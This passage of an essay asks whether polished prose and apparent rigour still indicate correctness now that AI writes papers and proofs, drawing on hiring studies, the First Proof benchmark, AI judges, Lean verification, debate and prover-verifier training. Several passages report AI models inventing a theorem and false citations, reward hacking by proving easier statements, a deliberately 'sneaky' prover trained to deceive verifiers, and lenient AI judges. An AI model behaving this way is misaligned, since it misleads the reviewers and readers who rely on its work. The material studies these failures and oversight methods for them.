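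The researchers fitted this model to data from before ChatGPT and estimated that employers would pay about $52 more for a worker whose ability was one standard deviation higher. They then simulated the same market without letters, which produced the 19% fall in how often employers hired the most able workers. Able workers tended to have higher costs, so they lost out when employers could compare little besides price. Workers as a group were 4% worse off. Employers were marginally better off because lower wages made up for less able workers, but journals don't save money in this way by accepting worse papers.

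Employers began to give tailored letters less weight soon after ChatGPT's release, but they did not ignore them. They would still pay about $15 for a letter one standard deviation better, down from $26, even though such a letter no longer predicted a good result. Employers with recent hiring experience adjusted more. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 51% among those who had hired someone in the three months before the AI tool's launch, and by 29% among the others.

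Other studies of hiring found smaller effects. In *Labor market signals* (2026), AI helped weaker applicants most but did not get them more interviews, because it mainly improved standard passages that recruiters gave little attention. Columbia Business School reports experiments by Bo Cowgill and colleagues in which AI reduced evaluators' ability to tell skilled candidates from less qualified ones by 4 to 9%.

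This research shows what happens when good prose becomes easy to produce, but none of it tests whether RLHF selects for convincing falsehoods. Training on approval also does not always make output clearer. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the model wrote programs that were harder to read after training.

### From prose to pedigree

Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors who can no longer rely on the writing may turn to the author's pedigree and institution, but they have no data on whether editors are doing this. The best evidence of such a switch comes from Freelancer.com, where employers relied more on workers' reputation scores. This mainly affected who got a first conversation, and reputation did not become significantly more important for final job offers. Cui and colleagues note that the shift towards reputation may favour established workers over newcomers.

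Unknown researchers with correct but heterodox claims would probably fare worse than new freelancers. A reputation on Freelancer.com is at least a track record of similar jobs, whereas a university's name is much weaker evidence that a particular surprising argument is sound. Someone like Heegner or Royen, with a single proof and no prestigious position, would have neither a track record nor a well-known affiliation. Hiding authors' names from referees would help only after an editor, who usually knows the names, had decided to send the paper out for review.

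Writing without AI would not protect such an author either. On Freelancer.com, the link between tailoring a cover letter and getting a callback weakened by 70% for letters written with the AI tool and by 36% for letters written without it.

However, AI also removes a disadvantage for non-native English writers that had little to do with the quality of their research. *Style over Substance?* (2026) describes preliminary evidence from 2020 that reviewers rated the same scientific content lower when the English read as non-native. It also cites a study of the medical journal *Stroke*, in which submissions from countries where English is not the main language had lower acceptance rates even after the researchers adjusted for other differences.

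Scientists who write in a second language seem to benefit from AI. On bioRxiv, researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions posted 89% more papers after adopting it, compared with 40% more for those with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. Names are only a rough guide to first language, and these figures measure the number of papers, not their quality. Still, a chatbot could have given Heegner's proof a more conventional presentation, or retyped Royen's in LaTeX within minutes.

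AI may also help readers find obscure work. After Microsoft added GPT-4 to its search engine Bing in February 2023, people who reached arXiv through Bing began to open less-cited papers, compared with people who came from Google. Researchers who adopted AI also cited work that was about 2% less prominent.

An example shows how the gains and losses can combine. Suppose an expert receives 100 papers by unknown authors, two of them correct, and has time to read 11. Before chatbots, one of the correct papers and ten of the wrong ones are well written. She reads those 11 and finds one correct paper. After chatbots, both correct papers and 90 of the wrong ones are well written, and she picks 11 of these 92 at random.

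| | Before chatbots | After chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that she reads the correct paper by the good writer | 100% | 12% |
| Chance that she reads the correct paper by the poor writer | 0% | 12% |
| Correct papers she finds, on average | 1 | 0.24 |
| Likelihood ratio of good writing | 4.9 | 1.09 |

The poor writer is better off, but the good writer is much worse off and the expert finds fewer correct papers overall. If she chose papers by affiliation instead, and neither author had a prestigious one, she would find none. She would do better with more time or a quick way to test the papers' claims.

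Kusumegi and colleagues suggest that specialised AI reviewers could provide such a test by checking methods and verifying claims, but the AI reviews that people already submit are not encouraging. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) grouped papers by one human reviewer's rating, then compared the scores they received from other human reviewers and from fully AI-generated reviews. The AI-generated reviews gave substantially higher scores than the human reviewers at every level of quality, and they were worse at telling good papers from bad, scoring the good ones barely higher. At *Organization Science*, where more than 30% of reviews showed some AI involvement, AI-generated reviews also covered a narrower range of topics than human ones.

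## Does apparent rigour still indicate a sound argument?

Equations, citations, division into cases, stock phrases such as "it suffices to show", and length all make an argument look rigorous. These features used to come mostly from people who had worked through their arguments carefully. An author who splits a proof into cases has usually thought about how it could fail, and one who cites a theorem has usually read it. But even an irrelevant equation may impress a reader who cannot follow the argument.

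In *The nonsense math effect* (2012), the mathematician Kimmo Eriksson tested whether a meaningless equation makes research look better. He asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to judge the quality of the research in two published papers, one in anthropology and one in sociology, from their abstracts. To one of the two abstracts he had added a sentence containing an equation from an unrelated paper, which made no sense there. If readers had ignored the equation, about half would have preferred the abstract that contained it. Among people with degrees in the humanities or social sciences, 62% preferred it, as did 73% of a mixed group that included education. Among those with degrees in mathematics, science or technology, 46% did, so they apparently gave the equation no credit.

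Because Eriksson kept the research the same, the experiment measures readers' reactions and cannot show whether papers with equations are better on average. But the readers who were not swayed by the equation were mostly those who could have checked one, and an expert judging an argument from a neighbouring field may not be able to.

### The signal that Tao thinks AI has broken

Terence Tao, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician at UCLA, makes a similar point about whole proofs. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, he says that terrible mathematicians used to be terrible writers too, emphasising the wrong things, but that "AI has broken that signal." He thinks AI systems are better at sounding right than at being right, and he warns that mathematicians may accept wrong arguments because they look rigorous. In The Decoder's *Math genius Terence Tao says that AI still can't "smell" bad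 math*, he says that the errors in AI-generated proofs are often subtle but turn out to be "really stupid" once found.

Tao also told Live Science that AI systems given a goal will "cheat like crazy" to achieve it, which describes reward hacking. But his remarks are an expert's impressions, and they can't show whether training rewarded the appearance of rigour or the models picked it up from the papers they learned to predict.

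### First Proof

A group of mathematicians has tested such impressions in a project called First Proof. In the original design, described in *First Proof* (2026), the group chose ten questions that its members had answered in their research but nobody had published answers to, and posted the answers online in encrypted form so that no AI system could look them up.

The first round ran from 5 to 14 February 2026. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that the group's own trials with AI produced confident proofs of all ten statements, two of which were correct. OpenAI posted its own attempts, and its chief scientist thought six had a high chance of being right. A month later, five appeared to be right, according to Howlett (2026) in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. Google's system seemed to have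 solved six, though experts disagreed about one of them. Between them, the two companies' systems had at least partially solved as many as eight of the ten. Not all of these results were unaided, because people had picked the best of a few attempts for some problems, according to OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*.

The second round, in June, was much stricter. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four AI systems themselves on ten new problems, with no human help and a 24-hour limit. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The others were harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times and have it check its own work. Thirty specialists refereed the proofs without knowing which system had written each one, and every proof had at least two referees. Of the 39 proofs, 17 passed, meaning they were essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.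 Three needed major revisions, and the editors rejected 19.

First Proof (2026) announced the results of a third round on 14 October. The round again had ten new problems, but this time wrong answers could earn negative scores.

| | February | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly available models without a harness | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 (ChatGPT 5.5 Pro) | 7 of 10 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Best system | 6 of 10 (Google, one disputed) | 6 of 10 (ProofCouncil, which lost one problem to a technical fault) | 9 of 10 (ProofCouncil) |
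| Grading | Informal discussion | Blind refereeing | Blind refereeing |

The numbers are only a rough measure of progress. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the second and third rounds into one success rate, because both the problems and the scoring changed. It also notes that "correct" allows small errors that are easy to fix.

### How the wrong proofs looked

All the proofs in the second round had to be LaTeX documents, so the first sign on Aaronson's list, the absence of TeX, could not help anyone spot a wrong proof. The instructions to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro also asked for careful lemmas (smaller results on the way to the main one), proofs or citations for every intermediate statement, and "the standards of rigor and scholarship prevailing in mathematical literature", and five of its ten answers passed.

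The referees' reports show that well-written proofs could be flawed and poorly written ones correct. One proof about matroids, abstract structures that generalise the idea of independence, was clear but lacked its most important step. In its place was a vague paragraph about standard arguments, with citations to important works that were irrelevant to the claim. Two proofs about lattices were essentially flawless, although one referee called the first "not well written" and another found the second hard to check line by line. In the third round, ProofCouncil got nine problems right, yet a third of its answers received negative average scores for exposition.

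Referees also complained repeatedly that the systems treated routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones. Tao attributes a similar fault to bad mathematicians, so some of the old signal remains in AI-written proofs. But the fault appeared in correct proofs too. All four systems solved a topology problem, and the referees said all four explained standard facts at unnecessary length while leaving out some of the less standard arguments.

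Citations helped the referees judge a proof only when the referees checked them. Their reports describe false or unsupported citations in at least ten of the 22 proofs that failed and in three or four of the 17 that passed. Missing citations were, if anything, more common in the proofs that passed. Three systems solved a geometry problem by adapting the argument of a published paper, and two of them didn't cite it. Omitting the source was bad scholarship, but following a sound proof closely made their own proofs more likely to be correct.

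However, Tao's claim that AI answers always look convincing is too strong. At least five of the 22 failed proofs included an acknowledgement that they were incomplete.

Some of the errors were unlike a human mathematician's. After the first round, Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford University, one of the organisers, told Howlett that the reaction to some mistakes was almost that no human "who would know what all these words mean" would make them. Howlett also describes models that cite a real result but overstate it, or bury a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who was not involved, says students make errors without trying to, whereas "the models are not very honest." Such errors are harder to catch because referees have learned where people go wrong. Someone who can write fluently about an advanced theory has normally mastered its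 basics, so a referee has little reason to check them.

In the second round, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro invented a theorem to solve a problem about when one four-dimensional box can be mapped onto another under certain limits on stretching. Its "Quoted Theorem" was essentially the statement to be proved. It attributed this theorem to a numbered proposition in a real paper by the mathematician who had set the problem, then deduced the result in a few lines. The paper contains no such statement. The Princeton system's attempt at the same problem contained two false inequalities on its first page. Multiplying all the lengths by *c* multiplies one side of each inequality by *c*⁴ and the other by *c*⁵, so each inequality fails when the lengths are made large enough or small enough, depending on which side is supposed to be bigger.

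### A proof that fails on one word

Another of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's failures was much harder to spot. The problem concerned an equation for something like the temperature along a thin rod. The ends stay at zero, heat spreads along the rod, random disturbances affect it everywhere, and an extremely sharp push acts wherever the temperature is exactly zero. A system like this can have a steady pattern of fluctuation, called an invariant measure. If the rod starts in a random state drawn from this pattern, its state at any later time follows the same pattern. The task was to prove or disprove that the system has at most one invariant measure.

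The model presented its proof as complete. It first used a correct, well-known method to find one steady pattern, μ. To rule out a second, it relied on a property called absolute continuity. This property holds for a given starting state if the system has zero probability of later being in any set of states to which μ gives zero probability. If it holds for *every* starting state, and μ is not a blend of several patterns, then there is no second pattern, because a second pattern would have to occupy states to which μ gives zero probability, and the system cannot stay in such states.

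But the theorem that the model cited guarantees the property only for *almost every* starting state, so there can be exceptions if μ gives them zero total probability. A simpler system shows why these exceptions break the proof. Suppose a house has two sealed rooms and a person wanders at random in one of them. Let μ be the pattern in which the person is equally likely to be anywhere in the left room. The property holds for every starting point in the left room, and μ gives the right room zero probability, so the property holds for almost every starting point. But someone who starts in the right room stays there for ever, which gives a second steady pattern. The "almost every" version is true even though there are two steady patterns, so it can't prove that there is only one.

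The theorem therefore leaves out exactly the states where a second pattern could exist. The model's text called the property at individual starting states the "key point", and the wrong citation hid the main difficulty. All three referees recommended rejection, and Abouzaid and colleagues say a non-expert would have trouble finding the error.

The conclusion was nevertheless true. ProofCouncil, built mainly on the same OpenAI model, proved it by a different route that impressed the referees, who rated the proof essentially flawless. An expert who rejects an unsound argument for a surprising claim has therefore not shown that the claim is false.

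### An error that an expert missed

The referees at First Proof knew that they were looking for errors, had two days together and could ask one another questions. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, was reading in more ordinary conditions, which he describes in Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026). He needed an account of a theory about objects called finite flat group schemes for his project to have a computer check a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He gave some classic papers to Claude Fable and ChatGPT, had them write the account together, and read it through.

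The day before a workshop in July, Buzzard passed the document to Logos, whose software turns ordinary mathematics into code that the proof checker Lean can verify. On the workshop's first day, Logos told him that one of the claims was false and gave an explicit counterexample. Buzzard, who had missed the error, looked and agreed.

This is one anecdote, and nobody knows how many errors Buzzard has caught in similar documents. But the mistake was in the description of a standard construction, the kind of passage experts tend to trust. A reader who saves time for the hardest step, as Greiffenhagen's referees do, would probably have missed it too.

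The day after the workshop, a colleague sent Buzzard a 12-page AI-written argument that answered a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck's with a counterexample. Buzzard had spent a week on the question earlier in his career, but he replied that he wasn't reading informal mathematics written by AI and asked for a version in Lean. It arrived four hours later, and he needed less than five minutes to satisfy himself that the counterexample was real.

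### Fourteen AI judges

Developers increasingly use AI systems to judge the work of other AI systems, so it matters whether apparent rigour also misleads these judges. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models that can read both text and images. Each judge received a picture (such as a chart or medical scan), a question about it and a proposed answer. The researchers kept the 96 wrong and 84 correct answers the same and changed only the explanations that came with them.

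| | No explanation | Plain justification | Step-by-step reasoning | Deliberate persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 42.4% | 29.7% | 28.6% | 29.9% |
| Correct answers rejected | 23.3% | 12.6% | 11.7% | 12.6% |

Judges' rate of rejecting wrong answers fell by 12.7 points when the answers came with a plain justification, and by 12.5 points when they came with a deliberately persuasive one. The persuasive explanations used 41 techniques, from threats to packing in information (the approach that worked best on British voters in Hackenburg and colleagues' study). Three models, two of which were also judges, rated how rhetorical each technique was, and these ratings did not correlate with how much the technique misled the judges.

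To find out whether the judges had become more lenient or less discriminating, Cai and colleagues calculated two quantities from signal detection theory:

discrimination = z(W) − z(C)

threshold = ½ [z(W) + z(C)]

Here W is the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects, C is the share of correct answers that it rejects, and z converts a share into a distance along a bell curve. The threshold fell by 0.39 to 0.45 on average, depending on the kind of explanation. Discrimination changed by less than 0.1, which is too little to distinguish from no change. The judges had become more lenient and were about as good as before at telling correct answers from wrong ones, though they had not been very good to begin with.

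Without explanations, the judges accepted 76.7% of correct answers and 57.6% of wrong ones, so the likelihood ratio for acceptance was 1.33 in favour of correctness. With plain justifications, that ratio fell to 1.24, but a rejection became stronger evidence of error because the judges rejected fewer correct answers. Their overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would hardly have noticed the change.

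The people in Wen and colleagues' experiment, in contrast, became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Cai and colleagues added ordinary explanations to fixed answers, whereas Wen and colleagues compared arguments from before and after training for approval. Perhaps any decent explanation makes a judge more lenient, and training for approval also makes right and wrong answers harder to tell apart. No experiment has tested both effects with the same judges.

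The AI judges did not give explanations credit for their form alone. When the explanation was generic text with no specific content, they became slightly stricter, and when it belonged to a different question, all 14 judges became stricter. Many of Eriksson's readers, by contrast, gave credit for an equation that had nothing to do with the research. The AI judges were misled by text that supported the particular answer they were judging, even on easy questions. They could answer 93% of these questions correctly by themselves, but persuasive explanations still reduced the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%.

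If the problem is leniency, telling judges to be strict should help. An instruction to decide conservatively raised their rejection of wrong answers by about a quarter on average, relative to persuasive explanations alone. The effect ranged from a gain of 22.7 points for one judge to a loss of one point for another. Explanations swayed the openly available models by about 20 points and most of the commercial ones by less. Two commercial models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation. These results all concern pictures, where a judge can look at the evidence directly, whereas a judge who reads a long proof has only the text.

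### More correct proofs, but no better sign

AI systems now produce far more correct mathematics than they did when Tao made his remarks. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists some of the results. In August 2026, OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems, all with proofs checked in Lean. The entries for November include the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture about prime numbers, and a heavily AI-assisted proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down without any outside force.

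On a single day in early October, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the problems were fully solved and 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Within days, three proofs were withdrawn and 14 needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues call normal for mathematics at this level.

An expert who opens an AI-written proof today should therefore start with a higher probability that it is right, but this doesn't make a rigorous style more informative. Suppose 95% of correct AI proofs and 90% of wrong ones look rigorous, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.06. The table applies that ratio to three invented starting probabilities.

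| Share of such proofs that are correct | 5% | 20% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability if the proof looks rigorous | 5.3% | 21% | 71% |
| Probability if it looks careless | 2.6% | 11% | 54% |

Looking rigorous raises the chance that a proof is correct by about one percentage point at most. If 70% of a source's proofs are correct, even a careless-looking one is probably correct, and it deserves far more trust than a rigorous-looking proof from a source that is right 20% of the time. A reader who has learned to trust polished AI proofs may think she is responding to the polish when she is relying on the source's record.

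That record depends heavily on who made the proof and how they chose it. In First Proof's third round, ProofCouncil solved nine of ten problems, while every answer from a system built on Kimi K3, a model anyone can download, contained major errors. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and released results on 372, so the low rate of withdrawals applies to a selected group. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports results without that selection, on 68 open problems picked in advance with $300 allowed for each. An early version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other models solved none.

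The success rate may be different again for claims that contradict accepted opinion. First Proof used only problems that a mathematician had already solved, and Abouzaid and colleagues found that the systems did best when a problem resembled something in the literature. We can infer little from a 70% success rate there about whether an argument is sound when the field rejects its conclusion.

Such arguments can still be right. In May 2026, ChatGPT disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. Buzzard recalls on Xena that the announcement came with statements from mathematicians who had been given early access and had checked the argument. Few AI proofs get that much attention. A month after OpenAI's October release, the set theorist Asaf Karagila wrote in *Blog posts from 2026* (2026) that most of the people he had talked to were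 in no rush to read the papers.

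## Which signs still separate correct claims from convincing ones?

A sign of correctness is useful to a judge only if it is harder to produce for a wrong claim than for a right one. Language models can produce confidence, polish and equations for both. A recent result in theoretical computer science contradicted what many researchers expected, but it persuaded experts through signs that are harder to imitate.

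### The matrix multiplication exponent

Multiplying two n-by-n matrices (grids of numbers) by the schoolbook method takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. When larger matrices are repeatedly divided into blocks, his method needs only about n^2.81 operations. The exponent ω is the lowest power of n that any method can reach, up to an arbitrarily small margin. It cannot be below 2, because the answer has n² entries. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, writes that decades of work had lowered the known upper limit to about 2.371 by 2024, and that many researchers expected the true value to be 2.

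Researchers who believed that ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, was 2 had little evidence for it. *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (Quanta Magazine, 2021) reports that opinions rested on "a sense of how the world should be". In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that ω was 2. He doubted them only because he knew of no strong argument on either side.

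On 2 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that ω is at most 9/4. On 24 November it released another, 111 pages long, that ω is exactly 9/4. Only the November result contradicted the prevailing view that ω is 2, because it showed that no method can beat 9/4. The faster method from October had left 2 possible. Experts therefore had different reasons to believe the two results.

### Rebuilding the faster method

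Several researchers rebuilt the October proof within a month. OpenAI had shown that fast algorithms must exist but had not constructed one. Pass (2026) constructed them explicitly in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, using ordinary whole-number arithmetic.

His starting point is a trick for multiplying one polynomial, A, by many others, P₁, P₂ and so on up to P with index c + 1. He multiplies A by the c differences P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and so on. He then shifts each result by one more power of z than the last and adds them up. Everything in the middle cancels, leaving A times P₁ and, c places further along, A times the last polynomial. If c is large enough, these two pieces do not overlap, so he can read off the first product and recover the others one by one. He uses the empty space between the two pieces to carry part of yet another product. Combining many such savings gives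 any exponent above

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) ÷ log(1 + 2/c),

which approaches 9/4 as c grows. At c = 10 it is about 2.367, already below the old record. The algorithm is useless in practice because its fixed costs are enormous, but a specialist can follow each step and test the cancellation with pen and paper.

*Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) had set out OpenAI's proof and an algorithm three days before Pass. Maier lists two further reworkings. Houxi Lü extended the key step to number systems that OpenAI's proof had not covered. Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam obtained the bound for all of them and showed that this kind of argument cannot do better than 9/4.

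These researchers did not discover the result independently. Pass says that his trick generalises one in OpenAI's paper. But he still had to derive the result by steps that were not in that paper. A reader who skims a wrong proof may praise it, but rebuilding the proof by another route is much harder, because somebody has to make the false step work. In Heegner's case, by contrast, mathematicians repeated a verdict without checking it themselves.

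### Accepting the part nobody expected

The November proof assumes that some algorithm beats 9/4 and derives a contradiction. Such an algorithm could repeatedly compress a type of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different, until the network was smaller than a separate theorem allows. Maier describes the structure as clear but the argument as long, new and dependent on other new manuscripts. By the end of November, no outsider had published a rebuilt version of the proof.

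Aaronson accepted it within a day, although he had never expected a proof that ω exceeds 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP. He thinks people may need years to understand the recent AI proofs, but he believes them sooner because OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly backed their claims with Lean proofs. So several human reworkings supported the half of the result that fitted expert opinion, while the half that contradicted that opinion relied mainly on a computer check.

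### What formal verification guarantees

An author using Lean writes the definitions, theorem and every step of the proof in a precise language. A small program at Lean's core checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Terence Tao told Live Science that forcing AI systems to write in such a language would, in principle, solve most of the problem of convincing but wrong proofs.

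A Lean proof can still mislead readers if the checking program has a bug, the proof rests on an unstated assumption, or the theorem does not mean what they think it means.

Running a second checker, written by other people, guards against bugs in the first. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reports that the website Go Check Yourself rebuilt OpenAI's code, which is more than 250,000 lines long, and that two separate checkers accepted it. The website also looked for hidden assumptions. An author can tell Lean to take a statement for granted or leave a marked gap in a proof, but software can list every such place. The website found no gaps and only the three standard axioms that Lean users normally accept. Readers can repeat the run themselves, but those who don't are relying on the website's word.

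No program can settle whether the theorem is the intended one. Suppose somebody wants to prove that there are infinitely many pairs of primes two apart. The correct formal statement is that for every number n there is a number p such that p is greater than n *and* both p and p + 2 are prime. A careless author might write that for every n there is a p such that *if* p is greater than n, then both are prime. This is trivially true because when p equals n, the condition after "if" is false, and the statement holds whether or not p and p + 2 are prime. Lean would correctly accept the proof, but the proof would not establish that any such pair of primes exists.

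*Bugs in LLM generated proofs* (Jones, 2026) describes a similar fault in AI-written proofs. A model replaces a problem with an easier one, proves that, and never shows that the two are equivalent. Reward hacking could make this more common. If a model is rewarded whenever Lean accepts a proof and is allowed to write the statement itself, it can earn more reward by choosing an easier statement.

The matrix multiplication proof has a small gap of this kind. Maier points out that OpenAI's paper covers algorithms that use division, but the Lean version allows only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Strassen showed in 1973 that, over infinite number systems, removing division does not change the exponent. OpenAI's paper also states a minimum number of multiplications for grids of every size, which the Lean proof does not cover.

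A theorem can also be true only because nothing meets its conditions. Two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed that the November paper implied a further result about ordinary computer circuits that test whether a list contains repeats: any such circuit must grow faster than the list. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that nobody at OpenAI had spotted this. OpenAI had formalised the theorem for its special networks but not for ordinary circuits, so the website Go Check Yourself wrote the missing translation. If the website's definition of a circuit had been so strict that no circuit could do the job, any lower bound on circuit size would have been true, because there would have been no counterexamples. To rule this out, the website built a working circuit for every word length from one upwards. Its definition allows no circuits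 for words of length zero, but this is harmless because the theorem concerns long lists.

An expert who receives a Lean proof still has to read the theorem and its definitions, but not the proof. OpenAI put the 9/4 statement in a separate file that Maier calls short and readable, and a tool called Comparator can check that the proof establishes exactly that statement. The expert can spend her hour on a few definitions instead of 111 pages. A wrong claim can easily come with a Lean proof of some other statement, but hardly ever with a proof of a statement that she has read and recognised as the claim.

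Mathematicians used to be slower to trust computers. Live Science recounts that in 1976 a computer checked thousands of cases to help prove that four colours are enough for any map. Confidence grew gradually, helped by a simpler computer proof in 1997 and a formally verified one in 2005.

Formal verification also covers only what can be expressed in the formal language. An economist could verify every line of algebra in a model whose assumptions about people are false.

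### A lone advocate and two debaters

An informed opponent may be able to check a claim that no program can. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested this with reading questions from QuALITY, the collection Wen and colleagues also used. Only the models, not the judges, could read the passage. In one condition, a single model argued for one of two answers, which was the wrong one half the time. In the other, two models argued for opposite answers.

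| Share of questions judged correctly | No help | Lone advocate | Two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model as judge | 48% | 54% | 76% |

People made a little over half as many mistakes when the debater had an opponent as when it argued alone. When Khan and colleagues selected more persuasive arguments for the debaters, the judges became more accurate. Persuasiveness had a different effect here because the debater with the wrong answer faced an opponent that had access to the same passage and whose task was to expose the error.

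In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to win debates. This raised the accuracy of a model judge by about four percentage points, but training models to persuade the same kind of judge without an opponent brought no such improvement.

Later results are more mixed. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found that debate beat a lone advocate on every kind of task they tried. But its advantage over letting the judge answer alone was clearest when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. In the 2026 experiment on competition mathematics, a critic raised peak accuracy only slightly but prevented the later decline.

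Debate's success on reading questions probably comes partly from quotation checks rather than argument. The debaters could quote the passage, and software marked the quotations that really appeared in it, so a judge could catch an invented quotation without understanding the dispute. When debaters disagree about a long proof, the judge may have no similar check. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a dishonest debater who builds an argument so complicated that the honest one knows it must contain a mistake but cannot find it. Referees of human proofs sometimes have the same problem.

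The judges in these experiments also had no stake in the answer and no professional opinion about the unfamiliar stories involved. An expert who hears a heterodox claim already has an opinion, and an opponent who defends the accepted view can appeal to it instead of finding a flaw. None of these studies tested whether debate helps a sceptical expert recognise a correct claim or merely gives her better reasons to stay sceptical. The benefit of debate also depends on the opponent's skill, because a weak critic's failure to find an error is little evidence that there isn't one.

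### Questioning the author

Authors can sometimes produce a convincing paper that they cannot explain. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying to use this difference between producing a paper and being able to explain it. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI tools let people make progress on important open problems without understanding the problem, the area or the reasons for studying it. The conference received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. Its organisers expected between 1,200 and 1,600 for 2027, and STOC lists 1,665.

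Each author may be named on at most five papers. They must also submit a video in which at least one human author appears and explains the paper. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* asks for 20 to 30 minutes on the problem, the main results, the ideas behind the proofs and how the authors overcame the difficulties. AI may help with the slides and editing but may not give the talk.

The video tests whether an author understands the work, not whether the work is correct. Many mathematicians have published wrong proofs that they understood thoroughly, and an author can submit a correct AI-written proof without understanding it. Understanding used to be linked to correctness because people who understood a subject made fewer mistakes and noticed more of them. That link is weaker when an AI system wrote the proof and the author came to understand it afterwards.

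A recorded talk is also easier to fake than a conversation. An author can rehearse a script written by a chatbot, and a viewer cannot interrupt to ask why the third lemma needs its second condition. A live question is harder to prepare for because the questioner chooses it after seeing the argument. She can ask what would go wrong if one assumption were dropped, or where the proof would fail for a statement known to be false. A good answer gives her something new to check. Answers from an AI system require more caution because a model can reply fluently to almost anything. They are useful mainly when she can test them, for instance by working out a small case.

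The organisers seem aware of most of these limits. STOC describes the policies as experiments, says that reviewers still mainly evaluate the paper, and justifies the video on the practical ground that speakers who can't answer basic questions are no use at a conference. However, STOC also lets reviewers reject a paper for a poor talk alone, without considering its technical merits, so a surface sign can again decide the outcome. Ramanujan, who was reluctant to explain his methods even to Hardy, might have done badly. Reviewers can also see authors' names, so the reputation effects that Davies and colleagues found among mathematicians could influence their decisions.

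### Training models to be easier to check

Developers could also try to make a model's arguments easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) studied this at OpenAI using school mathematics problems with known answers. They first trained a model only to get the answers right. Its accuracy improved, but its solutions became harder for people to follow. Human judges with limited time made nearly twice as many errors checking these solutions as they did checking solutions from a less heavily trained model.

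This result complicates the usual remedy for reward hacking, which is to replace human approval with a reward for correctness. That change removes the incentive to please a judge, but it provides no incentive to make the reasoning readable. If only the final answer counts, a clear derivation and an unreadable one earn the same reward.

Kirchner and colleagues then trained two kinds of model against each other, repeating three steps:

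1. A small model, the verifier, learns from solutions labelled right or wrong to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A larger model, the prover, writes solutions in two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In the "sneaky" role, it earns a reward for *wrong* solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
3. The new solutions, with their correct labels, become training material for the next verifier.

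The sneaky role keeps the verifier from relying on surface signs. If wrong solutions usually looked careless, the verifier could do well by penalising carelessness, and the helpful prover could score well through neat formatting. Once the verifier has been trained on many neat wrong solutions, neatness no longer predicts the label. The verifier then has to rely on features that a wrong solution can't easily copy, such as steps that are easy to follow and lead to the next one, and the helpful prover is rewarded for writing that way.

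The verifier became harder to fool over successive rounds. People also became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions, although they had taken no part in the training. However, the model trained to be checkable gained only about half as much accuracy as the one trained for correctness alone. A user who can check the answers might accept the smaller gain because she can discard more of the wrong ones, but someone who uses every answer unchecked would be better off with the more accurate model.

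People became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. The training had produced both a model that wrote checkable arguments and a skilled deceiver. So an easy-to-follow style isn't a reliable sign of correctness to a stranger who receives a document, because a stranger, unlike the developer, doesn't know which role the model was trained for.

The method also needs the right answers in advance, since both the rewards and the verifier's labels depend on them. These answers are available for school mathematics, but labels from experts would pass on any mistaken consensus, as with calibration rewards. A developer could avoid this by training on settled questions and hoping that the model also writes checkable arguments on unsettled ones. Kirchner and colleagues found that training a model to write solutions a small verifier could check also made them easier for human judges to check,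 but on the same kind of problem.

### Fields without a checker

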